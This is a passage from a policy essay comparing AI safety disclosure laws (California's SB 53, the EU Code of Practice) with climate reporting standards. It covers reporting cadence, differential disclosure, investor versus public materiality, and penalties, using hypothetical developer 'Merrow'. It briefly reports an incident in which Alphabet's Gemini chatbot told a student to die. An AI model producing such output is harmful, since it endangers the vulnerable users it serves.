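OpenAI released three models between June and September 2026. Many customers would have moved to the third before a yearly report on the first came out, so the climate rules' yearly timetable is too slow for information about individual models.

The AI instruments already solve most of this problem by tying reports to releases. Only the general review of the framework is yearly.

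The rules themselves can also go out of date. The experts who led the Code's drafting recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and a way to make emergency updates in rare cases. Their statement was published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code's text. Two years is a long time in AI, so the emergency updates may matter more than the regular reviews.

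Annual reporting still has advantages over release reports. Suppose Merrow releases six models in a year, gives four of them the full four weeks of outside tests, and ends testing early for the other two. A reader would have to compare all six release reports to notice. A yearly table would show in one line that four out of six models got the full four weeks, and readers could compare that figure with the previous year's.

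A fixed date also prevents a developer from avoiding publication by not releasing a model. If Merrow keeps its most capable model for its own staff, SB 53 never requires it to publish a transparency report on that model. Climate rules require Tarrant to report its emissions every year, whether or not it launches a new cement.

### Details that help attackers or rivals

Merrow has a better reason for secrecy than most companies that report on climate, because a list of the biological questions that its filter fails to block could help someone build a weapon. A description of Tarrant's pipeline doesn't carry that risk.

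A law can deal with this by giving different readers different versions of a disclosure. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, which proposes sharing safety-critical information with government, industry and civil society, calls this "differential disclosure" and suggests it to address concerns about intellectual property. The Code similarly provides full documents to the AI Office and summaries to the public.

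Most of Merrow's eight answers would need little protection. Merrow should give the exact test questions and the weak points of its safeguards only to a regulator. Rivals might learn something about Merrow's research from its forecast for the next tier, but they would learn less from a range of dates than from a single month. Merrow could also publish its budget as a range, as ESRS E1 allows for future spending on climate plans. An attacker probably wouldn't benefit from knowing which executive is responsible or that the laboratory has two other clients.

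Exemptions tend to grow, however, as companies press for them. The Omnibus I law gave companies "expanded rights to withhold information" from their sustainability reports (Exten-Wright, 2026, *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*). An AI developer can also have two motives for withholding a test score. If a model scores just below the danger threshold, publishing the score might help an attacker choose which model to use, and it would embarrass the developer.

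Someone outside the company therefore has to see what it has removed. In the EU, the AI Office can do this. California lets developers redact text but does not require them to send the unredacted version to anyone, so it lacks the usual safeguard against abuse.

### Investors as readers of public risks

IFRS S2 is written for investors, but the people most at risk from a dangerous AI model may own no shares in the company that made it. An AI law modelled on IFRS S2 could therefore produce excellent information about the lawsuits a company might face but very little about the deaths its model might cause.

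Allmendinger and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection. They collected incidents in which AI systems had caused harm and matched them with the companies' mandatory filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Those filings have to cover risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing.

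In half the cases, it had done neither. The result depended heavily on who suffered the harm. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or democratic processes.

In November 2024, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk behind the chatbot's message before and after the incident, but never covered the type behind the loss of traffic.

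These figures probably make the companies' disclosure look better than it was. A general sentence about AI could count as disclosure, and almost half of the valid matches rested on such sentences. AI models classified the incidents and filings, but a human coder agreed closely with the classifications in samples of each. Even when disclosure of any AI harm counted as a match, 26% of incidents had no match.

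The objection is strong against IFRS S2 but weak against the AI instruments, because neither of them defines what matters by its importance to investors. SB 53 covers deaths, serious injuries and property damage, and expressly excludes falls in share value. The Code covers risks to public health, safety and society as a whole. In this respect both are closer to ESRS E1, which includes a company's effects on other people, than to IFRS S2.

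Requiring companies to write for the public does not determine which risks they must cover. A framework under SB 53 would also leave out the Turkish news outlets' lost traffic, because nobody died and the property damage presumably did not reach $1 billion. The Code is broader, since signatories must draw on examples such as risks to democratic processes and risks from concentrated power when they compile their own lists.

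Investors also have power over the company that the public often lacks. They can sell their shares, vote against directors and sometimes sue. A Californian who finds that Merrow has broken a promise in its framework can only complain to the attorney general. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could make investors care about harms by holding companies to account for them. A $1 million penalty would hardly make Merrow's investors care, because the company earns that much in about ten hours.

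### Does a binding promise reward vague words?

Merrow's lawyers will prefer "adequate safeguards" to "safeguards that stop 99% of test attacks", because a vague promise is harder to break. A binding duty meant to make these documents reliable might therefore lead companies to leave out useful detail.

The strength of this incentive depends on the penalty. Suppose that Merrow has a one-in-ten chance each year of being penalized for breaking a precise promise. Under SB 53, the expected penalty for one violation is at most 10% of $1 million, or $100,000. That is probably too little to determine how a company with $900 million in revenue writes its framework. If the maximum were 5% of turnover, as in Article 22, the expected penalty would be up to $4.5 million, and the company's lawyers would check the wording closely. Raising the penalty without setting rules on content would therefore make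 vague wording more valuable.

Merrow may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine, and precise promises can bring bad publicity too, as OpenAI found when critics counted the promised ratings that were missing. Yet OpenAI promised those ratings when SB 53 was already in force, probably because of the Code, so another rule can outweigh the incentive to be vague.

Companies also write vaguely when no rule binds them. Voluntary climate plans often gave few details of short-term actions and spending. Mandatory disclosure without a duty to act can have the same problem. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) looks for lessons in cybersecurity, where the record is partly a warning. Early studies linked companies' disclosures of cybersecurity risk to later breaches, according to research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues. But investors learn very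 little from a risk disclosure that every company makes, and the link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose such risks regardless of how exposed they were.

Losing some promises may do no harm. ClientEarth argues that investors are better off without a climate statement that directors could make only by being reckless or dishonest. The same is true of a safety promise that Merrow never expected to keep. The argument is weaker for an ambitious promise that Merrow sincerely hoped to keep and might have worked harder to fulfil because it was public. SB 53 makes no allowance for best efforts, so a cautious lawyer would delete both kinds of promise.

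Merrow can protect itself without being vague by stating specific exceptions. It could promise four weeks of outside tests "unless the laboratory becomes unavailable, in which case we will announce the delay and find another within 60 days". This allows for bad luck and still lets an outsider detect a breach. A legislature could encourage such wording by treating specific exceptions more leniently than general ones like "where appropriate".

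A more direct remedy is to specify the minimum a framework must contain. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to describe their approach "in detail", and the Code requires measurable tiers. Under such a rule, Merrow would have to replace "threshold X" with a test and a score. The Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53 discusses, among other early choices, how much detail California should require. Minimum content requirements make a clause checkable but not strict, since Merrow could still set X at 80%.

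Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) compares SB 53 with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections, verification and monitoring as well as physical containment. It concludes that the California law is not enough for a technology the law treats as potentially catastrophic. A legislature convinced by this would set or approve risk thresholds itself rather than leave them to developers, but it would have difficulty knowing where to set them. Governments agreed on 1.5°C in a treaty after decades of climate science, and companies still argue about what it means for a single cement works. There is no comparable agreement on how much help with a biological weapon an AI model would have to give to cross a threshold.

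ESRS E1 suggests a milder version, in which a company compares its target with a reference value and explains any gap but does not have to close it. If a public body published a provisional reference of 30% for the laboratory exercise, Merrow would have to explain why its own threshold is 10 points higher. The body could revise the reference as evidence improved. A poor reference would do less damage than a poor legal limit, though companies might treat it as officially safe and stop looking for problems below it.

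The remaining remedy would require developers to publish a change to their framework before it takes effect, along with a list of the models it would affect. SB 53 and the Code both require reasons for a change, but neither requires advance publication. Suppose Merrow raises X from 40% to 50% the day before a launch, so that its new model, at 44%, no longer needs the stronger safeguards. If Merrow had to publish the change first, readers could object before the decision was final.

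This would also make frameworks harder to change, which could discourage precise commitments. One reason a developer can be precise is that it can later correct a promise that turns out to be unworkable. If California restricted changes without regulating content, Merrow's lawyers would have more reason to insist on vague terms such as "adequate safeguards" from the start. A rule on changes therefore works best alongside a rule on minimum content, with an exception that lets developers quickly make a framework stricter.
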